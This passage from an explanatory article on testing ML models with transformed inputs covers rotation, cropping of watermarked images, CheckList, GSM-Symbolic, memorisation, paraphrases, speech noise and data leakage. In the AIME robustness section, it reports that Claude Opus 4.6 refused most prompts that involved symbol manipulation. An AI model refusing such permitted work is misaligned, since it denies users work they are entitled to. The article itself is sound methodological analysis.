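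A control using a trivial change, such as saving the picture again, would also help. Switching off randomness guarantees the same description for the same file, but a model may reword its answer when the file changes even slightly. The control would show how much of the drift in mood is due to rotation, though a trivial change seems very unlikely to explain the gorilla.

Mithila also reports that a different model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, gave fully consistent descriptions at every angle after further training on 24 rotated copies made from four pictures. Training on so little data seems unlikely to fix the problem in general, and descriptions can be consistent across angles but still wrong.

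### Meta's detector and the cropped images

In July 2026, two journalists applied the same method to a Meta tool that checks whether a picture came from the company's AI models. Meta had just released a preview of the tool alongside a new image generator, Muse Image. Muse Image puts an invisible watermark called Content Seal into every picture, and the tool looks for that watermark. Meta said on its website that the tool could recognise the company's own AI images even after cropping.

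In a Reuters report, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, Vyas and Davis (2026) describe a test of Meta's detector on 40 images from Muse Image. The detector verified all 40 originals but failed to verify 22 of them (55%) after they were cropped to roughly a third to a half of their original size.

The cropped pictures needed no new labels, because the label records where a picture came from, not what it shows. An image made by Muse Image is still an AI image after half of it is cropped away, whereas cropping a photograph of a macaw can remove the head that identifies the species. The usual check of asking people what they see would be useless here because the watermark is invisible, but it was also unnecessary because the originals were known to come from Muse Image.

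The tool gave the right answer for every original, so all 22 failures appeared only after cropping. Meta responded that the tool was a preview. It said the watermark is designed to survive common edits, but the signal may be lost if an image is heavily cropped.

It is hard to judge whether these crops count as heavy, partly because "size" can mean two things. If it means area, and the crop keeps the picture's proportions, cutting to a half leaves about 71% of the width and cutting to a third leaves about 58%. Many people crop that much before posting a picture. If it means width and height, the crops kept only 11% to 25% of the area, and Meta's reply is more persuasive. A tester could settle the matter by cropping every image to 90%, 80%, 70% and so on of its area, and reporting the share verified at each step. Meta would then also need to give a numerical limit, since "common edits" and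 "heavily cropped" don't specify one.

Google and OpenAI have both warned that altered images can defeat their detection tools too. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies image forensics, told Reuters that cropping, resizing, heavy compression or editing may weaken watermarks, depending on their design, though he had not evaluated Meta's tool. Sarah Barrington, a researcher at Berkeley, argued that catching even 90% of AI images would be a great improvement on catching none. That seems right as a general defence of watermarking, but Meta's tool caught 45% of these cropped images.

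All 40 images came from Muse Image, so the test couldn't measure how often the tool would wrongly attribute a real photograph to Meta. A tool that labelled every image "made by Meta" would have got a perfect score. A failure to verify an image doesn't mean that it is real, although a person who uploads a suspicious image and gets no confirmation may well think it does.

### Comparing the results

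The test sets range from nine pictures to many thousands, which limits what each result can support. The intervals below reflect only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of images, treated as a random sample:

| Test | Images | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 network trained on random settings | 10,000 | 58.9% right at all 775 settings | 58% to 60% |
| Traffic signs, shifted and rescaled | about 12,400 | 85.5% right at every setting | 85% to 86% |
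| Skin lesions, altered in several ways | 101 | 15.8% with a changed decision | 10% to 24% |
| GPT-5 naming a 90° turn | 50 | 41% correct | 28% to 55% |
| Meta's tool on cropped images | 40 | 55% not verified | 40% to 69% |

The interval for traffic signs is too narrow, because the test images probably show only about 400 physical signs. If a network that fails on one picture of a sign tends to fail on the others too, the interval runs from about 82% to 89%.

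Niu and colleagues report a margin beside each RotBench score, such as 3 points for GPT-5's 41% on 90-degree turns, but it covers only the variation between two runs on the same 50 pictures. With other pictures, the score could easily differ by 10 points. GPT-5's score is therefore too close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% to show that GPT-5 is worse at recognising 90-degree turns, though the results do show that it is much worse at recognising quarter turns than upright pictures.

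A small test can refute a broad claim. Meta said that its tool works on cropped images, and 22 failures out of 40 contradict that as a general statement, whatever the exact failure rate. A newspaper or an election office can't use this result to estimate how many cropped images the tool will miss, because that depends on how people crop their pictures. The Gemma-3 thesis used nine hand-picked pictures, so a confidence interval for the failure rate would be meaningless, but one man described as a gorilla is enough to show that the model can fail in this way.

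The results can't be ranked against each other, even where they are precise, because the tests measured different things. The 58.9% on CIFAR10 required a correct answer at 775 settings, while the Reuters figure counts failures after cropping. The traffic sign score leaves out images that the network got wrong before they were transformed, and the skin lesion figure counts changed decisions, so it leaves out lesions that the network got wrong every time. The tests may also have used different angles, which could help explain why rotation seems to do far less harm to traffic sign classifiers than to CIFAR10 networks. The 30 degrees used on CIFAR10 is twice the largest rotation in the sign classifiers' training, and Berghoff and colleagues give their exact test ranges in a separate technical report. Finding out which kind of network is more robust would require testing both at the same angles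 and counting failures in the same way.

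## How does the method carry over to text, speech and code?

The procedure is the same for a sentence, a recording or a program as for a photograph, but the tester has to change the label more often. A mathematics problem with new numbers, for instance, usually has a new answer. Here is one item for each way a label can behave:

| Label | Original item | Altered item | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
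| Stays the same | A tweet to an airline: "no thanks" | "no thakns" | Same sentiment as before |
| Moves in a known direction | "your service sucks" | The same tweet with "You are lame." at the end | No more positive than before |
| Needs recomputing | 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and a tube of balls make 62 toys. How many balls? (14) | 30 blocks, 12 animals, 20 rings and a tube of balls make 152 toys | 90 |

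Adding a web address to a tweet, adding background noise to a recording or renaming the variables in a program should also leave the label unchanged. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question should leave the correct answer unchanged too, but the answer key may need a new letter. For example, if "Paris" is the correct answer and moves from B to D, the key must change from B to D.

A test is weaker when the tester knows only which way the output should change. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint makes it more negative, but nobody can say exactly by how much. The test therefore checks only that the sentiment score does not become more positive, so a model that ignores the added sentence passes.

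### CheckList and the commercial sentiment systems

The two tweets come from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses short, newly written sentences with known labels. An invariance test alters existing text in a way that should not affect the answer, and a directional expectation test alters it in a way that should shift the answer in a particular direction. The last two types are forms of metamorphic testing and need no labels.

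Templates supply most of the new sentences. The tester writes a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" and a list of words for each slot, and the software produces every combination. Five negations, ten verbs and twenty nouns give 1,000 labelled sentences. A language model can suggest words for a slot, and the tester then sorts them into positive, negative and neutral.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to three commercial services that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. These are some of the failure rates from November 2019:

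| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add a random web address or username | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| "The food is not poor" and similar | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and similar | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |

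The invariance tests in the first three rows count a failure only if the answer changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. This excludes small shifts across a threshold, like those suspected in the skin lesion study.

Some of these weaknesses had not shown up on ordinary test data. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the standard validation sentences that contained a negation. But they failed 74% and 30% of template sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Few people write like that, so the failure rates don't predict how often a service makes mistakes on real tweets. Sentences from one template also tend to fail together, so a failure rate of 100% may reflect a single fault.

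The grid seems to help testers find bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those working unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, those with the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Microsoft's team found many new bugs in a session of about five hours, even though its service had already gone through many rounds of testing. The three services may have changed in the years since, but the tests still serve as models for others. ISO's 2025 draft on robustness takes its text examples from CheckList.

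### GSM-Symbolic and the dispute over its drops

The toy problem comes from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems that developers have long used to compare language models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. Each template marks the names and numbers that can vary, gives a range for each number, and includes conditions such as "the answer must be a whole number". They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 sets of 100, and tested 25 models on all of them.

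Phi-3.5-mini's scores on its best and worst sets were about 15 points apart, even though every set required the same reasoning. Of the 25 models, 22 scored higher on the 100 original questions than they did on average across the sets of variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning, and that some had seen the original questions in training.

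ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* disputed both findings on statistical grounds. A model that gets 82.1% of questions right, as Phi-3.5-mini did on the variants, will not get exactly 82 right in every set of 100. If each answer were an independent coin toss with that probability, the standard deviation of the scores would be

√(0.821 × 0.179 / 100) = 3.8 points.

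The observed standard deviation was 3.4, so we would expect a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst of 50 scores.

The score on the originals is uncertain for the same reason. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the 100 originals right, which gives a 95% interval from 80% to 93%, and its average on the variants falls within that interval. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the 88% as exact. When the ICLR Blogposts critique allowed for uncertainty in the original scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better.

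Two of those four results look doubtful, Gemma-7b's apparent fall from 50% to 25.6% and Llama3-8b's apparent rise from 61% to 74.6%. Both depend on the models' averages on the variants, and in the published table each model has exactly the same average and standard deviation as its instruction-tuned version. Somebody probably copied a row.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a coin toss is the wrong comparison. A solver that understands a problem should get every version right, so they would expect almost no spread, at least when only the names change. This is a fair point about reliability, but it does not show that models do worse on variants than on originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

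*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models. Its statistical model gives each template its own baseline difficulty, so it compares variants with the original they came from. This is closer to a paired comparison, and probably more sensitive than the earlier critique's test, which ignored the pairing. The paper found a significant change in 8 of the 20 models, not including Gemma-7b. Chance alone would produce about one at the 5% level, so the effect is real for some models, though much less general than the 2024 paper implied.

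### Where newer models stand

Recent models lose little accuracy when names and numbers change. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning step by step, was 1.3 percentage points less accurate on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems than on the originals. Letting the model write and run Python code did not make it more robust. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reworded and reformatted the same 100 source problems, and the stronger models tested, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled most of these changes. The older GPT-4o-mini did badly when irrelevant or lengthy material surrounded the question.

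Irrelevant material also caused the largest drops in accuracy in a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who added clauses to maths problems that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice the first number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but two models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% when problems included such clauses.

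*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether such clauses are really irrelevant. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its problems, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, of which 945 were usable. Adding these clauses reproduced the large drop, but GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of them as truly irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's shots were later ruled to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total. On the 117 remaining problems, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

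This shows how easily an "irrelevant" addition can break a label, but it doesn't settle what happened in 2024. A language model used as a filter may keep the clauses that language models easily ignore, and that selection would make the drop disappear. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. This makes selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. People would have to judge the clauses to resolve the question.

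Harder problems and stranger changes still separate models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranged the text of problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two smaller open models. On one set of problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked horizontally across the page and 65% when it snaked vertically. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it refused to process most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The score counts refusals as wrong answers, but they need a different fix from reasoning mistakes, so testers should count the two separately.

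### Detecting memorised test items

Fresh variants can also reveal memorisation. Public test questions often end up in training data, and a model that has memorised "14" as the answer to the toy problem will seem able to solve it. With new numbers the answer is 90, so the memorised answer is wrong. A model that does well on the originals but worse on equally difficult variants was probably trained on the originals.

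The comparison isn't a fair test of robustness if the variants are harder than the originals. In the published template for the toy problem, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it could never produce the original 62 and 14. The ICLR Blogposts critique measured how often two models add numbers of various lengths correctly, and used this to predict their arithmetic accuracy on the template. For Phi-3.5-mini, the predicted chance of getting all three operations right was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers nearer the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. One template can't represent all hundred, but the variants were found to use larger numbers across the benchmark in general.

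Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in every question by adding up their base-10 logarithms:

*γ* = Σ log₁₀(*n*).

The value of *γ* is 5.1 for the original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, and 6.0 for the variant with 30, 12, 20 and 152. Overall, the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. When the researchers included *γ* in their statistical model, the difference between originals and variants stopped being significant for four of the eight affected models. That doesn't prove that number size caused the whole difference in those four, because adding a related variable also makes the estimate less precise.

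A tester can avoid the problem by drawing numbers of the same size as the originals. The tester can also run, as a control, a model that cannot have seen the test, for instance because its developers trained it before the questions appeared. In an invented example, the suspect model scores 88% on the originals and 80% on the variants, while the unexposed model scores 85% and 80%. The unexposed model drops 5 points, so greater difficulty can explain about 5 points of the suspect model's 8-point drop. The other 3 points are the evidence for memorisation. The two models should be about equally able, because a much stronger unexposed model might score as well on the variants as on the originals even if the variants are harder for the suspect model.

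Researchers can also deliberately expose models to test items during training. *Hubble* (2025) trained some models on data containing test items and others on data without them. On one test set both kinds did very well, but the exposed models did better on items that had appeared in training more than 16 times. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) makes memorization easier to detect by cutting off the model's written working. A model that can answer the original questions without written working, but fails on equally difficult variants, is probably remembering the answers.

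Rewording questions can also expose memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that rewording questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, reduced accuracy most in the subjects whose questions appeared most often online. This is consistent with memorisation, although questions in those subjects may also be harder to reword without changing their meaning.

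A model with a small gap may still be contaminated, because its developers may have trained it on variants as well as originals. *DVD* (2026) simulates this by adding rewritten test problems to training data. GSM-Symbolic's questions and templates are public, so Claude Haiku 4.5's small drop could partly reflect exposure to the variants. Filling the templates with new numbers would be a better check than reusing the published versions, but it can't rule out training on the templates.

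### Why paraphrases need checking

Rewording a question without changing its meaning requires understanding it, whereas software can rotate any photograph by 15 degrees without knowing what it shows. Even a small change in wording can change the answer. For example, replacing "at least 5" with "more than 5" excludes 5. The instructions to human checkers in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) list common paraphrasing errors, including a lost "not", a changed number or name, a reversed comparison, and a swap between who did something and who it was done to.

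Testers usually ask a language model to write the paraphrases, and the choice of model matters a great deal. In *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, researchers read 50 paraphrases from each of three models:

| Paraphrasing model | Same meaning | Unambiguous | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 68% | 96% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 80% | 94% |

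Gemma's paraphrases read well, but more than a third of them changed the meaning of the question. The sample was small, but the share that kept the right meaning was probably between 48% and 74%. A solver that answered every paraphrase correctly as written could lose up to 38 points on such a set when marked against the original answers, and the tester might attribute the loss to sensitivity to wording.

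Automatic filters help remove paraphrases that change the meaning of the original. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), researchers kept a paraphrase only if several language-model judges all agreed that it had the same meaning. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter on more than 92% of them in every dataset. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports 96.9% to 98.0% agreement on 1,072 pairs. Three datasets appear in both papers with the same number of pairs, so the papers may describe the same human check and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

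An error rate of 2% or 3% is small compared with a drop of 30 points, but not compared with the drops of 1 to 3 points that the best models now show.

### Noise in speech and edits to code

For speech, the usual transformation is to add recorded noise at a stated signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio compares the power of the speech, *P*ₛ, with the power of the noise, *P*ₙ, in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(*P*ₛ / *P*ₙ).

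At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 10 decibels ten times, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. To reach a chosen ratio, the software multiplies the noise waveform by

*g* = √(*P*ₛ / (*P*ₙ × 10^(SNR/10))).

If *P*ₛ is 0.04, *P*ₙ is 0.01 and the target is 10 decibels, *g* is √0.4, or about 0.63. The transcript of the original recording remains the label.

The tester should measure speech power only while someone is talking. If half the recording is silence, averaging over all of it halves *P*ₛ, and a test labelled "10 decibels" has a signal-to-noise ratio of 13 decibels during the speech. Two laboratories can therefore report the same ratio for tests of different difficulty.

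Adding noise can also make the label unreliable. ISO lists distant speech in the background among the conditions that a German speech recogniser should handle. If the second voice is faint, the main speaker's words are still the right transcript. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, both voices are equally loud, and the recording alone may not show whose words the system should write down. Adding noise also doesn't fully reproduce speech in a noisy room, because people tend to raise their voices and speak differently when they can't hear themselves. Some variations need new recordings. One is Austrian German, which differs in words as well as pronunciation and is ISO's example of a condition outside the German system's domain.

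Transformed code is easier to check than transformed text or speech, because a computer can run it. Take a function that multiplies `price` by `count`. Renaming the variables to `a` and `b` doesn't change what the function does, and the tester can run both versions on thousands of inputs to look for mistakes in the edit. Reordering independent statements or adding an unused variable also leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

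As with images, a transformation may preserve the label for one task but not for another. If the model has to predict the function's output for 3 and 4, the answer is 12 whatever the names are. If it has to explain what the function is for, the renaming has removed the only hint that it calculates a cost. If the label is the line number of a bug on line 12, adding two lines of comments above the bug changes the correct label to 14.

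Testers can also leave the code alone and change the request. In text-to-SQL tasks, a model turns a question into a database query, and the correct query stays the same when the question is reworded. *SPENCE* (2026) uses such rewordings to look for memorised benchmark items. It ranks the rewordings by how far their sentence structure departs from the original. People judged more than 85% of 300 rewordings equivalent to the original question, and this share did not vary systematically with rank. If a model's accuracy falls steadily as the structure departs further from the original, incorrect labels are an unlikely cause of the trend. They could still account for part of the drop at every rank, because up to 15% of the rewordings changed the question at least slightly.

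## Can a transformed test set serve as the final evaluation?

A transformed test set usually can't serve as the final evaluation. Developers hold back a final evaluation set to estimate how the finished system will perform in use, so each condition should occur in it about as often as it does in use. In a transformed test set, the tester decides how often each condition occurs. For example, rotating every sign by 15 degrees shows how well a classifier handles leaning signs, but not how well it will perform on real roads, where most signs are upright.

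### The tester chooses the mix

Suppose a carmaker has to choose between two classifiers, with these invented results:

| | Upright signs | Rotated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% |
| Model B | 93% | 92% |

Model B is 12 points better on the rotated copies, so it would win any comparison based on them alone. If a share *q* of the signs on the road lean, A's accuracy in use is (95 − 15*q*)% and B's is (93 − *q*)%. The two are equal when *q* is one seventh, or about 14%. If 2% of signs lean, A is better, by 94.7% to 93.0%. If half of them lean, B is better, by 92.5% to 87.5%.

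To estimate accuracy in use from separate results like these, the tester can weight each condition by its frequency:

accuracy in use = Σₖ *π*ₖ*A*ₖ,

where *π*ₖ is the share of inputs in use that belong to condition *k* and *A*ₖ is the accuracy under that condition. Every input has to belong to exactly one condition.

The formula requires the real frequencies, which testers often don't know. If a survey shows only that between 5% and 20% of signs lean, the carmaker can't choose, because A leads by 1.3 points at 5% and B leads by 0.8 points at 20%.

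It also requires the artificial variation to affect the models' accuracy as natural variation does. Real leaning signs may be harder to read than rotated copies, for example because the lorry that bent the pole also scratched the sign. Suppose that 20% of signs lean, and that A reads 79% of real leaning signs correctly and B only 85%. A then has the higher overall accuracy after all, at 91.8% to B's 91.4%.

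Errors of this kind matter less when the condition is rare. If 2% of signs lean, a 20-point error in the accuracy on leaning signs changes the overall estimate by 0.4 points. But then the rotated copies contribute very little to the estimate, and the tester could have used the untouched images alone.

### Does artificial variation behave like the natural kind?

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Others used only unmodified photographs, including ImageNetV2, a new test set collected to reproduce the original.

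A network that is more accurate on the standard test set usually does better on every other set too, so the researchers separated robustness from accuracy. Let acc₁ be a network's accuracy on the standard set and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one. They fitted a curve *β* that predicts acc₂ from acc₁ for networks with ordinary training, and defined effective robustness as

*ρ* = acc₂ − *β*(acc₁).

For example, if ordinary networks that score 76% on the standard test set typically score 64% on the new one, a network that scores 76% on the standard set and 66% on the new one has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

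Many networks with special training had high effective robustness to artificial changes but little or none on ImageNetV2. Across the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounted for only about 6% of the variance in the other. For tiny pixel changes chosen to mislead the network, the correlation was −0.05.

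This is good evidence that an average over many corruptions doesn't measure robustness in general, but Taori and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker evidence about any single corruption. ImageNetV2 differs from the original test set in ways that nobody has fully described, so it can't be used to test whether performance on artificial blur predicts performance on real blur.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested whether methods that help networks on the artificially corrupted images of ImageNet-C also help on real blurry photographs. They collected 1,000 such photographs from Flickr, showing objects from 100 ImageNet classes. Every method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. Training on heavily distorted images also reduced the error rate on paintings, toys and other depictions of objects from 63.9% to 53.2%.

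They call these results a "resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks, which seems too strong. Blur is only one of the four groups of corruption in ImageNet-C. And a benchmark can show which methods reduce errors without giving the right error rate, which a final evaluation has to estimate.

Two other datasets in the same study show that artificial changes can miss large weaknesses. In one, networks learned to identify types of shop from 200,000 street photographs taken in North America in 2019. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. The error rate rose only from 27.2% to 28.6% on photographs from an older camera, but it rose to 56.7% on photographs from France, probably because the buildings and shop designs look different. Training on random mixtures of simple distortions reduced the French figure only to 55.4%. Rotating or blurring the American photographs would not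 have revealed this weakness, because the buildings and shop designs in them would still be American.

The other dataset contains photographs of clothes, some of them largely hidden behind other things. Deleting rectangles from the training images, an obvious way to imitate this, raised the score on heavily hidden clothes by 1.4 points, but it also raised the score on ordinary pictures by 1.3 points. Repainting the training images in the style of artworks, which hides nothing, raised the score on heavily hidden clothes by 2.0 points. These differences are small, but they suggest that blank rectangles are a poor imitation of the things that hide clothes in photographs, such as arms and bags.

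Video provides a natural counterpart to small rotations and shifts. Taori and colleagues used two sets of video clips in which neighbouring frames look almost the same to people. For each chosen frame, they counted the network's worst answer across a neighbourhood of 20 frames. Networks trained to resist tiny pixel changes did better on this measure than their accuracy on the chosen frames predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. Their robustness therefore carried over to natural variation, but the training also made them less accurate overall. Among networks with the common ResNet-50 design, those trained this way had worst-frame accuracy that was on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on the two sets than those trained ordinarily. Someone who reported only the drop between frames would therefore have recommended the networks with lower worst-frame accuracy.

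Testers can also label the natural variation already in a set of pictures instead of altering them. *ImageNet-X* (2022) argues that artificial changes are unlikely to capture natural changes in pose, lighting, scale or background. It provides human labels for such factors in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so testers can measure, for example, a model's accuracy on objects in unusual poses.

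A tester can check the rotated signs in the same way, by comparing the model's accuracy on photographs of signs that really lean with its accuracy on copies rotated by similar angles. With 300 photographs of leaning signs, an accuracy near 90% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. If the two accuracies are close, the rotated copies can reasonably stand in for leaning signs in the weighting formula.

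### Natural test sets can mislead too

A set of untouched photographs doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) argues that people who use benchmark scores to predict performance elsewhere assume the test data vary in the same way as the data the model will be used on, and that in complex tasks this is almost never true. An animal in front of an automatic wildlife camera can appear at any distance and angle, against any background and beside other species, and no test set covers all the combinations.

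Their clearest example is a network trained on more than 3 million wildlife photographs from 18 American studies. It was about 97% accurate on images like those it had trained on, but its accuracy fell to as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region. They conclude that the only true way to evaluate a model for a particular deployment is to use data from that deployment. In the meantime, they want researchers to publish their test images and link to online tools that let users run a model on their own labelled pictures.

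The 36% is the worst result, and other evidence is more encouraging. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a 2026 review of AI for wildlife cameras, describes the evidence on new locations as conflicting. Some studies report steep drops in performance, while others report that classifiers trained on varied data from many sites work acceptably at new ones.

A benchmark can also rank models correctly while giving the wrong accuracy for each. For the 78 networks with ordinary training that Taori and colleagues tested, accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, although every network did worse on ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues put the drop at 11% to 14%, and cite a later estimate that it would be only 3.6% after correcting for bias in how the new photographs were selected. So O'Shea-Wheller and Murray are right that a score from one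 place may not hold in another, but they go too far in suggesting that most benchmark comparisons are severely misleading.

Their argument applies even more strongly to transformed sets. Rotating a photograph from one forest doesn't add the animals, plants or cameras of another. The transformed set has all the gaps of the original, plus a mix of orientations that the tester made up.

### Copies on both sides of the split

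If developers make transformed copies before dividing the data into training and test sets, near-copies of the same photograph can end up in both sets. The model has then, in effect, already been trained on those test images and their labels. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during development.

Random splitting makes such leakage almost certain. Suppose a developer makes eight versions of each image, randomly puts 60% of all the versions in the training set and splits the rest between validation and test. For any version in the test set, the probability that none of the other seven is in the training set is 0.4⁷, or about 0.2%. So about 99.8% of the test images have at least one near-copy in the training data.

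Ameen, Badary and colleagues (2023), in *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?*, measured how much accuracy is inflated by leakage, where versions of the same image end up in both the training and test data. They photographed tissue on 90 microscope slides, which gave 11,759 usable images of bladder cancer or inflammation, and made eight versions of each by rotating and flipping it. They then trained four networks to distinguish the two diagnoses. The highest accuracy was 99.38% when they made the versions before splitting the data, and 97.15% when they set the test images aside first and then transformed them. Leakage therefore made the lowest error rate look more than four times smaller, at 0.62% instead of 2.85%.

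Even the 97.15% may be too high. There were about 130 images per slide on average. The researchers say they kept the two diagnoses in proportion when they split the images, but they do not mention grouping the images by slide. If images of the same tissue were in both the training and test sets, the networks could have learned to recognise a slide's particular colour or texture.

Lee, Cheon and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of data leakage in estimating the diagnostic performance*, show how large such an effect can be. They used recordings of brain activity from 77 people with post-traumatic stress disorder and 58 without it. To get more training data, they cut each one-minute recording into shorter pieces, sometimes with overlaps. They then compared two ways of splitting the data. In the first, all pieces from one person went into the same set. In the second, the pieces were assigned at random.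 These are the results for EEGNet, one of their two networks:

| How the data were split | Uncut recordings | 10-second pieces | Overlapping 10-second pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| By person | 74.8% | 79.9% | 78.1% |
| At random | 74.3% | 97.8% | 99.9% |

The two methods are the same for uncut recordings, because each person has only one recording. Their results differ only after the recordings are cut. A network trained on one piece of a person's recording can apparently match another piece to the same person and output the diagnosis it learned for them, but this doesn't help it diagnose a new patient.

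Lee and colleagues scored the two splits differently, which could explain part of the gap. In the split by person, they counted a person as correctly diagnosed only if more than 60% of that person's pieces were classified correctly. In the random split, they scored each piece separately. The gap was also smaller for their other network, at about 6 points for pieces of the same length, so leakage doesn't inflate every result equally.

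*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, also found large differences. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Duplicates in both the training and test sets raised AUC by 4.82 points on one dataset and 3.57 on another, the two datasets where the effect was most visible. Rescaling the data before splitting them, which is also a form of leakage, had little effect on average.

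Some published datasets already contain leakage. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*, a study of networks that classify scans of the retina, examined several versions of a public dataset. In one version, the training and test sets overlapped by 92%, and networks scored much higher on it than on a later version with no overlap.

To prevent leakage, developers should group each original with everything they will make from it, and split the groups before transforming anything. *MLHNet-Lung*, a 2026 study of lung scans, first divided the original images, with 1,300 in each of the three sets, and then made 3,900 extra images from the training originals only. It screened for duplicates and left the validation and test images unchanged. But it had no patient identifiers, so different scans of one patient could still have ended up in different sets.

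Splitting the data before transforming it doesn't solve every problem with transformed test data. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that a model may learn features that the transformed data has and the originals lack, and that a test set transformed in the same way won't reveal this. The black corners of rotated images are one such feature.

*Food Origin Authenticity Using Deep Learning and Citizen Science*, a 2026 study of bananas, points out that enlarging a test set with transformed copies before the split doesn't provide independent test samples. Transforming test data is most tempting when there is little of it.

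### Reusing the test to choose a model

A transformed test set is meant to guide development. For example, if the tester finds that the classifier misreads leaning signs, the developers change the training and the tester runs the test again. After several rounds, the score on that set is no longer an unbiased estimate of performance, because the developers have kept the changes that happened to raise it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls this test-set erosion. One sign of it is a test score that rises from version to version without a matching gain on independent data.

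Choosing the best of several models by their test scores is enough to bias the winner's score upward. Suppose developers test 20 models on 2,000 images, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 90%. The standard error of each score is 0.67 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best score would on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, or 91.3%. On new images, the winner would score about 90%. In practice, models tend to fail on the same difficult images, which makes the bias smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, it would be about 0.9 points.

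Selecting images because a particular model misclassified them can make a test unfair. ImageNet-A, one of the natural sets in Taori and colleagues' study, contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 network had misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Similarly, if a tester keeps only the rotated signs that model A misclassified, the test targets A's weaknesses and would be an unfair way to compare A with B.

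Developers can also compromise the final evaluation set without running a model on its original images. If they use rotated copies of those images to choose between models, they are choosing a model that suits those particular signs, along with their dirt, shadows and backgrounds. The originals show the same signs, so they are no longer fully independent. Developers should therefore use the validation images to make any copies they need during development.

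### Where orientation has no meaning

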